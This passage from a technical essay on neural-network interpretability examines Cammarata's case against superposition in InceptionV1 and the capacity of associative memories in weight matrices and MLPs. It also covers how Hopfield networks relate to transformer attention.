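Their other example was the 2019 circuit, in which one InceptionV1 neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. It feeds several neurons in the next layer that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than another pure car neuron. Olah and colleagues reasoned that cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, so later layers could still separate them and the network would save a neuron. Because the network already had a pure car neuron before the mixing, the mixing did not look like a failure to separate cars from dogs.

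Cammarata now interprets both examples differently, according to 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone. Neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape. A fox's pointed face and a jet of flame both activate it, while round things such as balls and wheels inhibit it. The old visualizations were misleading because the search for the strongest activation took shortcuts, and because the training photographs contain so many cats and dogs that fur and whiskers appeared in the results. Cammarata's team kept the search closer to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked at what inhibits the neuron most.

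It is plausible that 4e:55 detects a V shape, but this needs more checking. Olah and colleagues listed seven kinds of evidence for their curve detectors, including responses to artificially drawn curves and a version of the circuit with weights set by hand. Similar tests would suit 4e:55. A plain drawn V should activate it, and a blunt car front should not. The V-shape explanation also has to account for the neuron's response to cat legs.

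高 reports that the "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical. Software agents traced the circuit, switched parts of it off, and found that the signal continues into separate circuits for cars and for dogs.

Spreading a car feature over several dog neurons saves space only if some later neuron can recover it, by adding up the neurons that carry it and cancelling the activity caused by dogs. Cammarata's main objection is that no later neuron does this, or in his words, "nothing reads that combination". He thinks car circuits do use these neurons, but to tell that something is facing forward.

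He also says he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published one. If he is right, superposition loses its founding example, but the toy models of 2022 and the geometry of nearly perpendicular directions don't depend on that example.

### The same network, retrained

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and the weak tools of the time, which made the result look even worse. He retrained the network with ordinary improvements that engineers have since found to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. He now finds 99–100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret.

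This is the best evidence in the essay. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixtures, the mixtures should have remained, because the network was no bigger than before.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them generally readable at every size. In smaller networks, a single car neuron covers many kinds of car, while larger networks have separate neurons for specific kinds. 高 describes a more extreme experiment that shrank an early layer called 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream to carry information around it, so everything had to pass through those ten neurons. All ten were readable, but each covered a broader range of features. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

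The 3b result is weaker evidence than it seems. In toy models, only sparse features share dimensions, and curves and circles appear in nearly every photograph, though less often at any one position. A layer that had lost the finer distinctions would also have ten readable neurons, so the strength of the evidence also depends on how much accuracy the network lost.

The last layer is also a favourable place to look for neurons with one main job, because in the original design it has 1,024 neurons for 1,000 categories, or about one neuron per category. Smaller versions of the network are more informative. A version with 100 neurons in its last layer still has to produce 1,000 category scores, each a weighted sum of those neurons' activations, and 1,000 weight vectors cannot all be perpendicular in 100 dimensions. Each neuron could still have a readable role, such as detecting wheels or long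 snouts, while each category is represented by a pattern over several neurons.

### Recursive generalization

Some neurons still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those, as training goes on. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

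Each step is small. The neuron would already respond somewhat to "diy" because it contains "iy". Since "diy" and "do it yourself" mean the same thing, an output that helps the model after one would probably help after the other. Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

高 illustrates the idea with a neuron for rapeseed flowers whose responses extend to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields, and eventually broccoli.

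Cammarata traces the idea to a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), a paper he worked on. He has since watched neurons develop over training and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. He also retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, which still gives messy late layers, and followed the least interpretable neurons he could find. They too had spread to neighbouring features.

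But such chains are easy to find. An imaginative person could connect almost any two things with a chain like the one from rapeseed to broccoli. Cat faces and car fronts, for example, both have a pair of shiny round objects side by side. A proposed chain is better evidence if the neuron acquired its responses in that order and still responds to the steps in between. It would also help to test how often people, or software agents, invent a convincing chain between randomly paired stimuli.

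Even if a genuine chain explains how a neuron became polysemantic, the neuron is still polysemantic. The letters "iy" in some other word have little to do with home repairs, so a researcher who sees the neuron activate still has to work out which of the two activated it. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### What each account predicts

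The two accounts make different predictions about which things should share a neuron.

| | Grouping related things | Packing unrelated things |
|---|---|---|
| What shares a neuron | Things with a common property, or a chain of small steps between them | Things that rarely occur together, whether or not they are related |
| A smaller network | Broader categories | More unrelated mixtures |
| A second training run | Similar kinds of grouping | Often different partners |
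| Later layers | Use the common property | Combine several neurons to recover each feature |

Many observations fit both explanations. Two models of car are related, but they are also unlikely to interfere because they seldom appear in the same photograph, so a neuron that responds to both is weak evidence for either explanation. Cat faces and car fronts are a better test because they rarely occur together and have no obvious connection. The interpretation of a neuron that responds to both therefore depends heavily on whether it is detecting a V shape they share.

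The prediction about second training runs applies mainly to independent features. When toy networks learn from correlated inputs, they arrange features similarly from run to run, and related features can have similar directions. Cammarata's criticism is therefore strongest against the simplest form of superposition, in which features share neurons with arbitrary partners. More recent versions take correlations into account, so meaningful groupings do not rule them out.

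### Readable neurons can carry distributed features

Polysemanticity is something researchers observe, whereas superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. Other causes are possible. For example, a network can multiply two numbers using the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}.$$

A neuron that helps to compute the first term responds when either $x$ or $y$ is large. It looks polysemantic to someone testing one number at a time, even though there are only two quantities and the network has plenty of room for both. A neuron may also look polysemantic because it tracks a single concept that the researcher doesn't know. A neuron for entropy would respond both to heating a gas and to mixing two gases, which might seem unrelated to someone who hasn't studied thermodynamics.

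Evidence against polysemanticity isn't necessarily evidence against superposition, because features can be in superposition even when every neuron has one clear role. For example, a network could have 20 neurons with roles such as "politician" or "from Indiana", and each person it knows could activate exactly three of them. There are 1,140 possible sets of three, so the network could represent far more people than it has neurons. A later neuron can recognize a person by averaging that person's three neurons. When only one person is present, the average is 1 for that person and at most 2/3 for anyone else. When two people are present, the average for an absent third person can also reach 1, which is an example of the interference that comes with superposition.

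Something similar happens in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues report that CLIP represents the vast majority of people it recognizes with combinations of neurons, often related ones, and not with a neuron for each person. Donald Trump does have his own neuron. The researchers labelled about 650 images by hand, and more than 90% of those that activated this neuron most strongly related to Trump. The neuron also responds weakly to Mike Pence and helps to represent him.

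In a sample of 50 CLIP neurons, researchers judged 76% interpretable. Another 18% were polysemantic, with parts that made sense separately, and they could not yet interpret the remaining 6%. Cammarata would probably call the Pence case ordinary composition, since Trump and Pence are related. But anyone who wants to find or remove everything the model represents about Pence still has to look at many neurons. Shone and Dunlap similarly describe facts in language models as distributed but still readable.

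### An activation function that made neurons easier to read

Architecture had already turned out to affect readability in language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinearity in the MLP layers with one they called SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x).$$

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. SoLU multiplies each number by its share, which leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but reduces (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size. SoLU therefore favours features that have a neuron to themselves.

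To compare models, raters spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading passages that strongly activated it, without knowing which model it came from. They marked a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the interpretable share from about 35% to 60%. At 64 layers, it raised the share only from 33% to 42%. The raters were some of the paper's authors, who later became more doubtful of the measure because a neuron whose strong activations fit one rule may still activate weakly on a mix of other things.

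The SoLU models performed as well as the ordinary ones, which helps Cammarata's case: two networks can be equally capable and yet differ greatly in how readable their neurons are. But this took an extra step. With SoLU alone, a model performed like one 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalization step after it removed the penalty, probably in part because normalization rescales the vector and so restores patterns that SoLU has shrunk. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After normalization, its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. (This check was informal, and the researcher knew which examples were which.)

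Elhage and colleagues took the results as moderate evidence for superposition, because performance recovered once the model could again use features spread over several neurons. Similarly, the neurons in the retrained InceptionV1 might be easy to read at high activations but still carry other features at low ones.

### From photographs to text

InceptionV1 has to tell 1,000 categories apart, while a language model has to predict text about anything. Many of the features a language model could use, such as one for a minor historical figure, are relevant to very few tokens. Toy models predict the most superposition when there are many such rare features, so an image classifier whose neurons mostly have one main job is limited evidence about language models. The original InceptionV1 also has no residual stream, which is where Linsefors expects a transformer's compression to be, rather than in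 its MLP neurons.

One of Cammarata's findings does have a parallel in language models. Elhage and colleagues noticed that a neuron in a small SoLU model sometimes seemed to split into several in a larger one. For example, a neuron for hexadecimal text was replaced by neurons for particular hexadecimal characters. The image networks showed the same pattern with cars.

Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. *MIT Technology Review* reported, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Most neurons could still be readable, because a list of what each one does would not explain how millions of them work together. For language models, the essay's central claim rests on preliminary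 audits of Qwen3-32B, from which Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job.

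## The case that weight matrices store associations as a sum

The dispute over neurons is about what a model's activations represent. What the model knows, such as that Paris is the capital of France, has to be in its weights, because the activations start afresh with every prompt. A simple account of how one set of weights could hold many facts is the correlation matrix memory, which Teuvo Kohonen described in 1972. It is a single matrix that stores associations by adding them up. (James Anderson published a similar idea the same year, and work on associative memories goes back at least to Karl Steinbuch's *Lernmatrix* of 1961.)

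Suppose association $i$ has a key $e_i$ and a value $u_i$, both vectors of $d$ numbers with length 1. Their outer product $u_i e_i^\top$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, in which each entry is one number from $u_i$ times one number from $e_i$. The memory is the sum of these matrices:

$$W = \sum_i u_i e_i^\top.$$

Multiplying it by one of the keys gives

$$W e_i = u_i + \sum_{k \neq i} (e_k \cdot e_i)\, u_k.$$

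The first term is the right value. The rest is interference from the other values, each weighted by how closely its key resembles the cue. Perpendicular keys would avoid this interference, but would limit the memory to $d$ items. To read the memory, one computes a score $u_j^\top W e_i$ for every value $u_j$ on a fixed list and picks the highest.

Training produces sums like this without being designed to. When a matrix multiplies an input vector, the gradient from one example is the outer product of an error vector and that input, so each step of gradient descent adds outer products to the matrix. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) point out in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a single step on a simple loss gives exactly Kohonen's sum. But any matrix is a sum of outer products, so the form alone proves little. The more substantive claim is that the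 terms correspond to separate associations, and that there can be many more of them than dimensions.

### Three keys in a plane

Take three keys in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart, and let each be its own value. The dot product of any two is −1/2. Adding up the three outer products gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the right value scores 1.5 and the two wrong ones score −0.75. Three items fit where perpendicular keys would allow two.

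This example is too easy a test. Its matrix is a multiple of the identity, which returns every vector unchanged apart from scale, so a thousand keys around the circle would work just as well if each were its own value. A memory should be able to store arbitrary pairs. The three keys still work when their values are shuffled, because every shuffle is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, and a matrix can do either.

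A two-by-two matrix cannot store every set of four key-value pairs. In one example, the keys and values are both the corners of a square centered at the origin, numbered in order. Key 1 should retrieve value 2, key 2 should retrieve value 1, and keys 3 and 4 should retrieve the values with their own numbers. Key 3 is the opposite of key 1, so any matrix must give it the opposite output. If key 1 retrieves value 2, then key 3 retrieves the opposite of value 2, which is value 4 instead of value 3.

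### A million numbers, 46,500 pairs

With many random vectors in many dimensions, such accidents become a matter of statistics. The score of value $j$ for key $i$ is

$$u_j^\top W e_i = \sum_k (u_j \cdot u_k)(e_k \cdot e_i).$$

Each stored item contributes a product of two overlaps. It does harm only if its key resembles the cue *and* its value resembles the competitor. For random vectors each overlap is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the product is about $1/d$. The contributions of $n$ items have random signs and add up to a typical size of

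$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{d}.$$

This stays small until $n$ approaches $d^2$, so the capacity grows roughly with the number of entries in the matrix rather than the number of dimensions.

The right value scores about 1, and it has to beat all its competitors at once. The largest of $n$ independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$ is about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$, with a natural logarithm. Setting this equal to 1 gives

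$$d^2 = 2\,n \log n.$$

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved that the threshold is $d^2 = 2n\log n$ when keys and values are random and $d$ is large. Some matrix almost certainly retrieves every value correctly if $d^2$ exceeds $2n\log n$ by any fixed percentage, and almost certainly no matrix does if $d^2$ falls short by any fixed percentage.

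A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix can therefore hold about 46,500 associations, compared with 1,000 if the keys had to be perpendicular. At that load $\sigma$ is 0.22, so a typical wrong score is well below the right score of 1. The logarithm appears only because the right score must also exceed the largest wrong score. Specifying one of 46,500 values for each of 46,500 keys takes about 720,000 bits, or 0.7 bits per matrix entry.

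Kohonen's plain sum does worse than the best matrix. To get every item right it needs $d^2$ to be about $8\,n\log n$, which cuts the 46,500 to about 13,200. In the plain sum the right scores fluctuate too, by the same $\sigma$. Most items are fine well beyond 13,200, but among so many there will be a few with an unusually low right score and an unusually high competitor. Barnfield and colleagues' proof deals with these few separately. It builds the plain sum on most of the coordinates and uses a reserved block of the others to raise the scores of the failing items. (The reserved share shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, but so slowly that with 46,500 items it would still be about three-quarters of the coordinates. This is a device for a proof and nobody should build a memory that way.)

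Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, independently found the same threshold. They simplified the problem by giving each key its own set of competing values, then used methods from statistical physics. They also predicted how the best matrix differs from the plain sum. With the plain sum, the scores of the correct values are high on average but scattered, while the best matrix puts nearly all of them just above the level needed to beat the strongest competitor. Restricting the matrix to rank $d/2$ lowers the largest possible $n \log n$ by only about 8%, and restricting it to rank $d/4$ lowers it by about 38%. This is relevant to transformers because the matrices in attention heads have low rank.

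Matrices of realistic size should store somewhat more than the formula predicts, because $\sqrt{2\log n}$ overestimates the highest competing score unless $n$ is extremely large. For 46,500 items it gives 4.6 standard deviations, but the typical maximum is nearer 4.2. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction, $d^2 \approx n(2\log n - 3\log\log n)$, which matches their simulations well and would raise the capacity of the 1,000 by 1,000 matrix to about 67,000 items.

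### Past the threshold

An overfull matrix still retains some information about its associations. If the same matrix stores 100,000 associations as a plain sum, $\sigma$ is 0.32, and a typical right score is still 3.2 standard deviations above the average wrong one. It exceeds more than 99.9% of the wrong scores, leaving about 80 above it. With a million associations, one per matrix entry, the median right value still scores higher than 84% of the others.

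Barnfield and colleagues calculated how many more associations a matrix can store when it is trained to rank the right value near the top rather than first. They require the right value to outscore the average of the top fraction of competitors, which guarantees it a place in that fraction. If the fraction is 1%, their formula allows about 123,000 associations in the 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, with nearly every right value in the top 1%. By the Gaussian approximation above, a plain sum storing the same number would put about 70% of the right values in the top 1%. One percent of 123,000 is still over 1,200 candidates, so the ranking alone can't identify the right one. It could be useful in the middle of a network, where a later layer may have other evidence about which candidate is right.

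### Shared answers and rare facts

The threshold assumes that every key has a value of its own. Having fewer distinct answers makes the task much harder. With only two possible answers, the result depends only on the sign of $(u_1 - u_2)^\top W e_i$, a single dot product between the key and one fixed vector. That vector has a thousand entries, so only a thousand combinations of the matrix's million numbers affect the answer. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a single dot product can sort about $2d$ random keys into two arbitrary groups. So the matrix that can link 46,500 keys to 46,500 different values can sort only about 2,000 keys into two arbitrary classes. Nichani and colleagues therefore restrict their theorem for linear memories to one-to-one associations.

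*Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) studies the harder case, where many keys share a few answers. It also makes some keys much more common than others, as words are in text, with the frequency of the $i$-th most common key proportional to $1/i^\alpha$. If the sum includes every association equally, it exceeds the matrix's capacity, and common facts are lost along with rare ones. Weighting each association by its frequency protects the common ones, but their interference overwhelms the rest. With random embeddings, the best approach up to logarithmic factors is to store only the $d$ or so most common associations, all at equal strength. For $\alpha = 2$, doubling $d$ then halves the error rate, whereas under frequency weighting it lowers the error rate by only about 16%.

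Gradient descent initially weights facts by frequency, since a fact that appears ten times as often contributes ten times as much to the gradient. In *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026) calculated how this limits storage when each key has its own value. They compared plain stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer training algorithm that evens out the strong and weak directions of each update. One step of gradient descent stores about $d^{1/(2\alpha)}$ items, and one step of Muon about $d^{1+1/(2\alpha)}$. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, that is 10 items against 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Over many steps, in a simplified version of the training process, both approach the limit of order $d^2$. In this model, ordinary training can therefore reach large capacities, but the choice of algorithm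 affects how soon.

### From one matrix to a layer of neurons

An MLP layer has two matrices with a nonlinearity between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed an influential way to interpret it. Each neuron's reading vector is a key, its output vector is the value, and its activation measures how well the input matches the key. Without the nonlinearity the layer would compute $\sum_i w^{\text{out}}_i (w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot x)$, which is Kohonen's memory with one pair per neuron. The nonlinearity lets the layer ignore poor matches. (The fit is looser for gated models such as Qwen3-8B, whose neurons have two reading vectors.)

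They tested the idea on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. Graduate students in language processing looked at the 25 text fragments that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons. The students found at least one repeated pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Some of these were closely related, such as fragments ending in the word "press" and fragments about the news media. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly about wording, while those in the upper layers were more often about meaning.

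The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues checked whether the token that a neuron's output vector promotes most is the token that came next in the neuron's top example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but thousands of times the 0.0004% expected by chance. An exact match with a single example is a strict test. Even so, the layers do not look much like a table of prompts and next words. Hundreds of neurons were typically active at once, and in at least 68% of cases the token that a whole layer promoted most was not the top token of any of its neurons.

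Even so, researchers still use the key-value interpretation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same formula and treats each neuron's output vector as a feature vector.

If each neuron holds one pair, a layer can hold only as many associations as it has neurons. Nichani and colleagues proved that it can do far better. A layer with $m$ neurons and $d$-dimensional inputs can store about $md$ associations, up to logarithmic factors, and the associations need not be one-to-one. In their construction the reading vectors are random. Each output vector is a weighted sum of the values of *all* the stored associations, where the weight depends on how strongly the neuron responds to each key. Added up over the neurons, the output for key $e_i$ is approximately

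$$\sum_k u_k\,(e_k \cdot e_i)^p$$

for some whole number $p$. The power suppresses interference. With $p = 3$, an overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.001, while the matching key still counts fully.

Every neuron in that network takes part in every association, and none is devoted mainly to one. A researcher would therefore learn almost nothing from examining a single neuron.

*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) uses a construction at the other extreme. All its embeddings are perpendicular, and each possible pair of a subject and an answer has its own three neurons. One of the three reads the subject together with any relation that links the pair, squares the result, and writes the answer. For "France" plus "capital", the neuron for France and Paris matches both parts of the input, so it reads 2 and outputs 4. Neurons that match only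 one part read 1 and output 1, and no wrong answer receives more than 2 in total. The network is perfectly readable but very wasteful, since 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers require three million neurons, and the embeddings need at least one dimension per vocabulary item.

Both networks are associative memories and both retrieve every fact, so knowing that an MLP is an associative memory doesn't tell us whether its neurons are readable. The theorems show that a network needs many more neurons if it gives each fact its own. They also show that a single matrix can store at most $d$ items if the embeddings are perpendicular, so large capacity requires vectors that overlap.

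### A small test of factual recall

A transformer also has to find the key in its input before it can look anything up. Nichani and colleagues built an artificial task that includes this step. Each sequence contains one subject token and one relation token at random positions among irrelevant tokens, and the model has to produce the matching answer. They proved that a one-layer transformer can answer perfectly if the number of either its attention weights or its MLP weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

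In the attention version, the matrices map "France" to a sum of everything the model has stored about France, perhaps Paris, the euro and the president. They map "capital" to a sum of all the capitals. Adding the two sums picks out their intersection, because only Paris is in both and gets a double score. In the MLP version, attention picks out the two tokens and adds their vectors, and the MLP uses the total as a key.

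In experiments with models of many shapes, the number of facts a model could learn to 99% accuracy grew linearly with its total parameter count. More attention weights could also make up for a smaller MLP, or a larger MLP for fewer attention weights, as long as attention remained large enough to find the relevant tokens.

When a simplified model is trained on data with many more subjects than relations, it first learns what kind of answer each relation calls for and only later learns to use the subject. In the intermediate stage, it would answer a question about the capital of France with the capital of a random country. Nichani and colleagues see this as a form of hallucination. A softmax attention head with random embeddings went through a similar stage.

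### What language does differently

These theorems assume random keys, arbitrary pairs, a clean cue and a fixed list of possible answers. Language violates all four assumptions, though some violations are harmless and others may help.

Real embeddings are not random. If the vectors are merely more spread out in some directions than in others, the best matrix can compensate, and Giorlandino and colleagues show that the capacity does not change. Near-duplicates with different values are harder to handle, because the matrix has to magnify the small difference between them, along with any noise in that direction. Two politicians, for example, may have almost the same vector but different birthdays. But related keys often have related values, and then the overlap helps. Spanish towns, for example, can have similar vectors and all lead to "Spain". Similarly, "December" helped to restore "Christmas"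 in the word networks of Prieto and colleagues.

A model also learns its embeddings, which can remove the limit. Cabannes and colleagues note that if each key has the same vector as its answer, the identity matrix retrieves the right answer for any number of keys. When they trained the embeddings along with the matrix, two dimensions were enough for 100 keys and five answers. But "France" cannot have the same vector as Paris, the euro and the French language at once, so this doesn't work for a model that uses the same embedding for many relations.

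Nichani and colleagues proved that a model with fixed embeddings needs at least about $N \log M$ bits, not counting those embeddings, to store $N$ arbitrary associations with $M$ possible answers. Huang and colleagues mention a 2026 construction by Ravfogel and others in which the size of the model grows only logarithmically with the number of subjects. For arbitrary facts, that presumably means the subjects' embeddings hold most of the information.

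The theorems' assumption of a clean cue, meaning an input of exactly $e_i$, is a more serious problem. A residual stream contains many other things, and the matrix multiplies those too. Interference grows with the length of the whole input vector. If the stream contains the key plus nine unrelated directions of equal strength, the squared length is ten times larger, and by the rough calculation above the 1,000 by 1,000 matrix can hold about 5,800 associations instead of 46,500. If some of the nine are also keys in the same matrix, their values come out at full strength alongside the right one.

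Finally, the capacity depends on choosing the answer from a fixed list. With 46,500 items in a plain sum, the output $We_i$ consists of the right value, with length 1, and interference with a length of about $\sqrt{n/d}$, or 6.8. The output therefore points in a very different direction from the right value, and the readout works only because it compares the candidates' scores. The last step of a language model is similar, since the unembedding matrix scores every token in the vocabulary. An earlier layer has no such step, so its output enters the residual stream with the interference included. A later neuron that reads one of the values with a dot product would pick up an error of about 0.22 from one such matrix and, if the errors are independent, about 0.68 from ten.

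## Attention compared with Hopfield networks

An associative memory can remove some of the interference in its output by feeding that output back in as a new cue until it stops changing. The best-known memory of this kind is the Hopfield network, which John Hopfield described in 1982. Attention in a transformer has the same formula as one step of a modern Hopfield network.

### The classical network

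A Hopfield network has $N$ units, each either +1 or −1. A weight $J_{ij}$ connects every pair of units, with the same value in both directions, and no unit connects to itself. The network stores $p$ patterns by adding up outer products, as Kohonen's memory does, with each pattern as its own value:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\sum_\mu \xi_i^\mu\, \xi_j^\mu}{N},$$

where $\xi_i^\mu$ is the value of unit $i$ in pattern $\mu$. Recall starts from a damaged copy of a pattern and updates one unit at a time. Unit $i$ adds up its weighted inputs, $h_i = \sum_j J_{ij}s_j$, and its new value $s_i$ is the sign of the total.

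This has to stop eventually, because every change lowers a quantity called the energy:

$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j.$$

Flipping unit $i$ changes the energy by $2 s_i h_i$, where $s_i$ is the old value. A unit flips only if $s_i$ and $h_i$ have opposite signs, so each flip lowers the energy. The network has finitely many states, so the energy must eventually stop falling. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, simulated a network of 400 units holding 18 random patterns. After 28% of the units in one pattern were flipped, the network restored the pattern completely.

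The argument that the network settles depends on symmetric weights. Suppose unit 1 copies unit 2, while unit 2 takes the opposite value to unit 1. Starting from (1, 1), unit 2 changes to −1, then unit 1 follows, then unit 2 changes back to 1, and so on without end. Even a symmetric network can settle on a state that isn't a stored pattern, such as the majority vote of three stored patterns, which partly agrees with all three.

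Interference between patterns limits how many a Hopfield network can store. When a network of $N$ units storing $p$ random patterns is showing one of them correctly, each unit receives a signal of size 1 plus interference of typical size $\sqrt{p/N}$. With 138 patterns in 1,000 units, the interference is about 0.37, enough to flip roughly 0.4% of the units. Each wrong unit then disturbs the others. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated in 1985 that in a large network these errors stay contained up to about $0.138N$ patterns, beyond which recall breaks down. According to the equations Dehghani gives, about 1.6% of units are wrong at that limit.

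Stricter criteria for recall reduce the number of patterns a network can store. *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues, 2017) quotes formulas for perfect recall. For 1,000 units, they allow about 72 patterns if one particular pattern has to be stable, and about 36 if all of them do.

These numbers are much smaller than the 46,500 associations that a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix can hold, but the counts aren't directly comparable. Recall in a Hopfield network means reproducing all 1,000 units of a pattern, while recall from the matrix only means picking an answer from a list. The 138 patterns contain at most 138,000 bits, stored in about 500,000 distinct weights. That is at most 0.28 bits per weight, compared with 0.7 for the matrix.

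### Sharper energies

Apart from a constant, the classical energy is a sum of squares, one for each pattern's overlap with the current state. Squaring doesn't favour a strong match enough, so many weak matches can outweigh it. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, replaced the square with a higher power:

$$E = -\sum_{\mu} \Big(\sum_i \xi_i^\mu s_i\Big)^n.$$

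Flipping one correct unit now raises the target pattern's contribution to the energy by about $2nN^{n-1}$. The noise from the other $K$ patterns grows only as $\sqrt{K N^{n-1}}$, so $K$ can grow as $N^{n-1}$. Under their formula for perfect recall, 1,000 units can store about 72 patterns with $n = 2$, about 24,000 with $n = 3$ and nearly 5 million with $n = 4$.

The smallest example in "Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition" has three units and four memories, the rows of the truth table for "exactly one of the two inputs is on". If the energy sums the squared overlaps between the state and each memory, all eight states have the same energy and the network can't recall anything. With cubed overlaps, the energy is $24\,s_1 s_2 s_3$, which is lowest at exactly the four memories, so the network can fill in the output from the two inputs.

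Demircigil and colleagues replaced the power with an exponential. They proved that the number of random patterns the network can store then grows almost as fast as $2^{N/2}$, and that the network can still repair damaged cues, although the limit is lower when it has to. For 100 units, their formulas give about $10^{15}$ patterns with undamaged cues and about $10^8$ if 10% of the units in each cue are wrong, compared with about 14 patterns for the classical network. *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories* (Lucibello and Mézard, 2023) later calculated the exact threshold for retrieving a typical pattern.

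The network still has to store the patterns. One way is to expand the cubic energy, which gives a weight for every triple of units instead of every pair. The other is to store each pattern as a separate list of numbers, so memory use grows with every pattern added. Dehghani warns that exponential capacity does not mean exponentially much data can be written into $N^2$ numbers.

### From an energy to attention

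Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the exponential version to vectors of ordinary numbers. Let the stored patterns $x_1, \dots, x_K$ be the columns of a matrix $X$, and let $q$ be the current state. Their energy, leaving out constants, is

$$E(q) = \frac{1}{2}\|q\|^2 - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i} e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot q}.$$

The second term rewards a close match to some pattern, and the first stops $q$ from growing without limit. The number $\beta$ determines how strongly the best match dominates. Differentiating gives

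$$\nabla E(q) = q - X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^\top q),$$

so a gradient step of size 1 leads to the update

$$q_{\text{new}} = X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^\top q).$$

This step never raises the energy. The logarithm in $E$ is a convex function of $q$, so it lies on or above its tangent. Replacing it with its tangent at the current $q$ gives a bowl-shaped function that equals $E$ at that point and is never below it. This function has its minimum at $q_{\text{new}}$, so the energy at $q_{\text{new}}$ is no higher than that minimum, which is no higher than the energy at $q$.

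An attention head computes $V\,\text{softmax}(K^\top q/\sqrt{d_k})$, where the columns of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values of the tokens it can attend to, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Setting $K = V = X$ and $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d_k}$ makes this formula identical to the Hopfield update. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) states that the match holds for a single head whose projection matrices are all the identity.

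The result of the update depends on $\beta$ and on how well separated the patterns are. For example, suppose the three patterns in a plane are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 0), and the first is the query.

| $\beta$ | Weights after one update | Where repeated updates settle |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | The first pattern |
| 5 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.00 | (0.9, 0.3), the average of the two similar patterns |
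| 0.1 | 0.36, 0.35, 0.29 | (0.29, 0.20), close to the average of all three |

Ramsauer and colleagues describe the same three regimes, in which the network retrieves a single pattern, an average over a cluster of patterns, or an average over all of them. They proved that one update gets extremely close to the right pattern if that pattern is well separated from the rest, and that the number of random patterns the memory can store grows exponentially with the patterns' dimension $d$. With the constants they give, the guaranteed capacity is only about 7 patterns for $d = 20$ and about 11 for $d = 75$, but these are lower bounds, and the true capacity may be far higher.

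"Hopfield Networks is All You Need" examined pretrained BERT models, which fill in missing words, to find out which regime real heads use. For each head, it counted how many tokens it took to make up 90% of the attention. Many heads in the lower layers spread their attention over more than half the tokens. The middle layers often had either broad or very narrow heads, and the last layers mostly had heads that averaged over a medium-sized group. These counts measure how widely attention spreads, but they don't show that any head is settling towards an energy minimum.

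### Kanerva's sparse distributed memory

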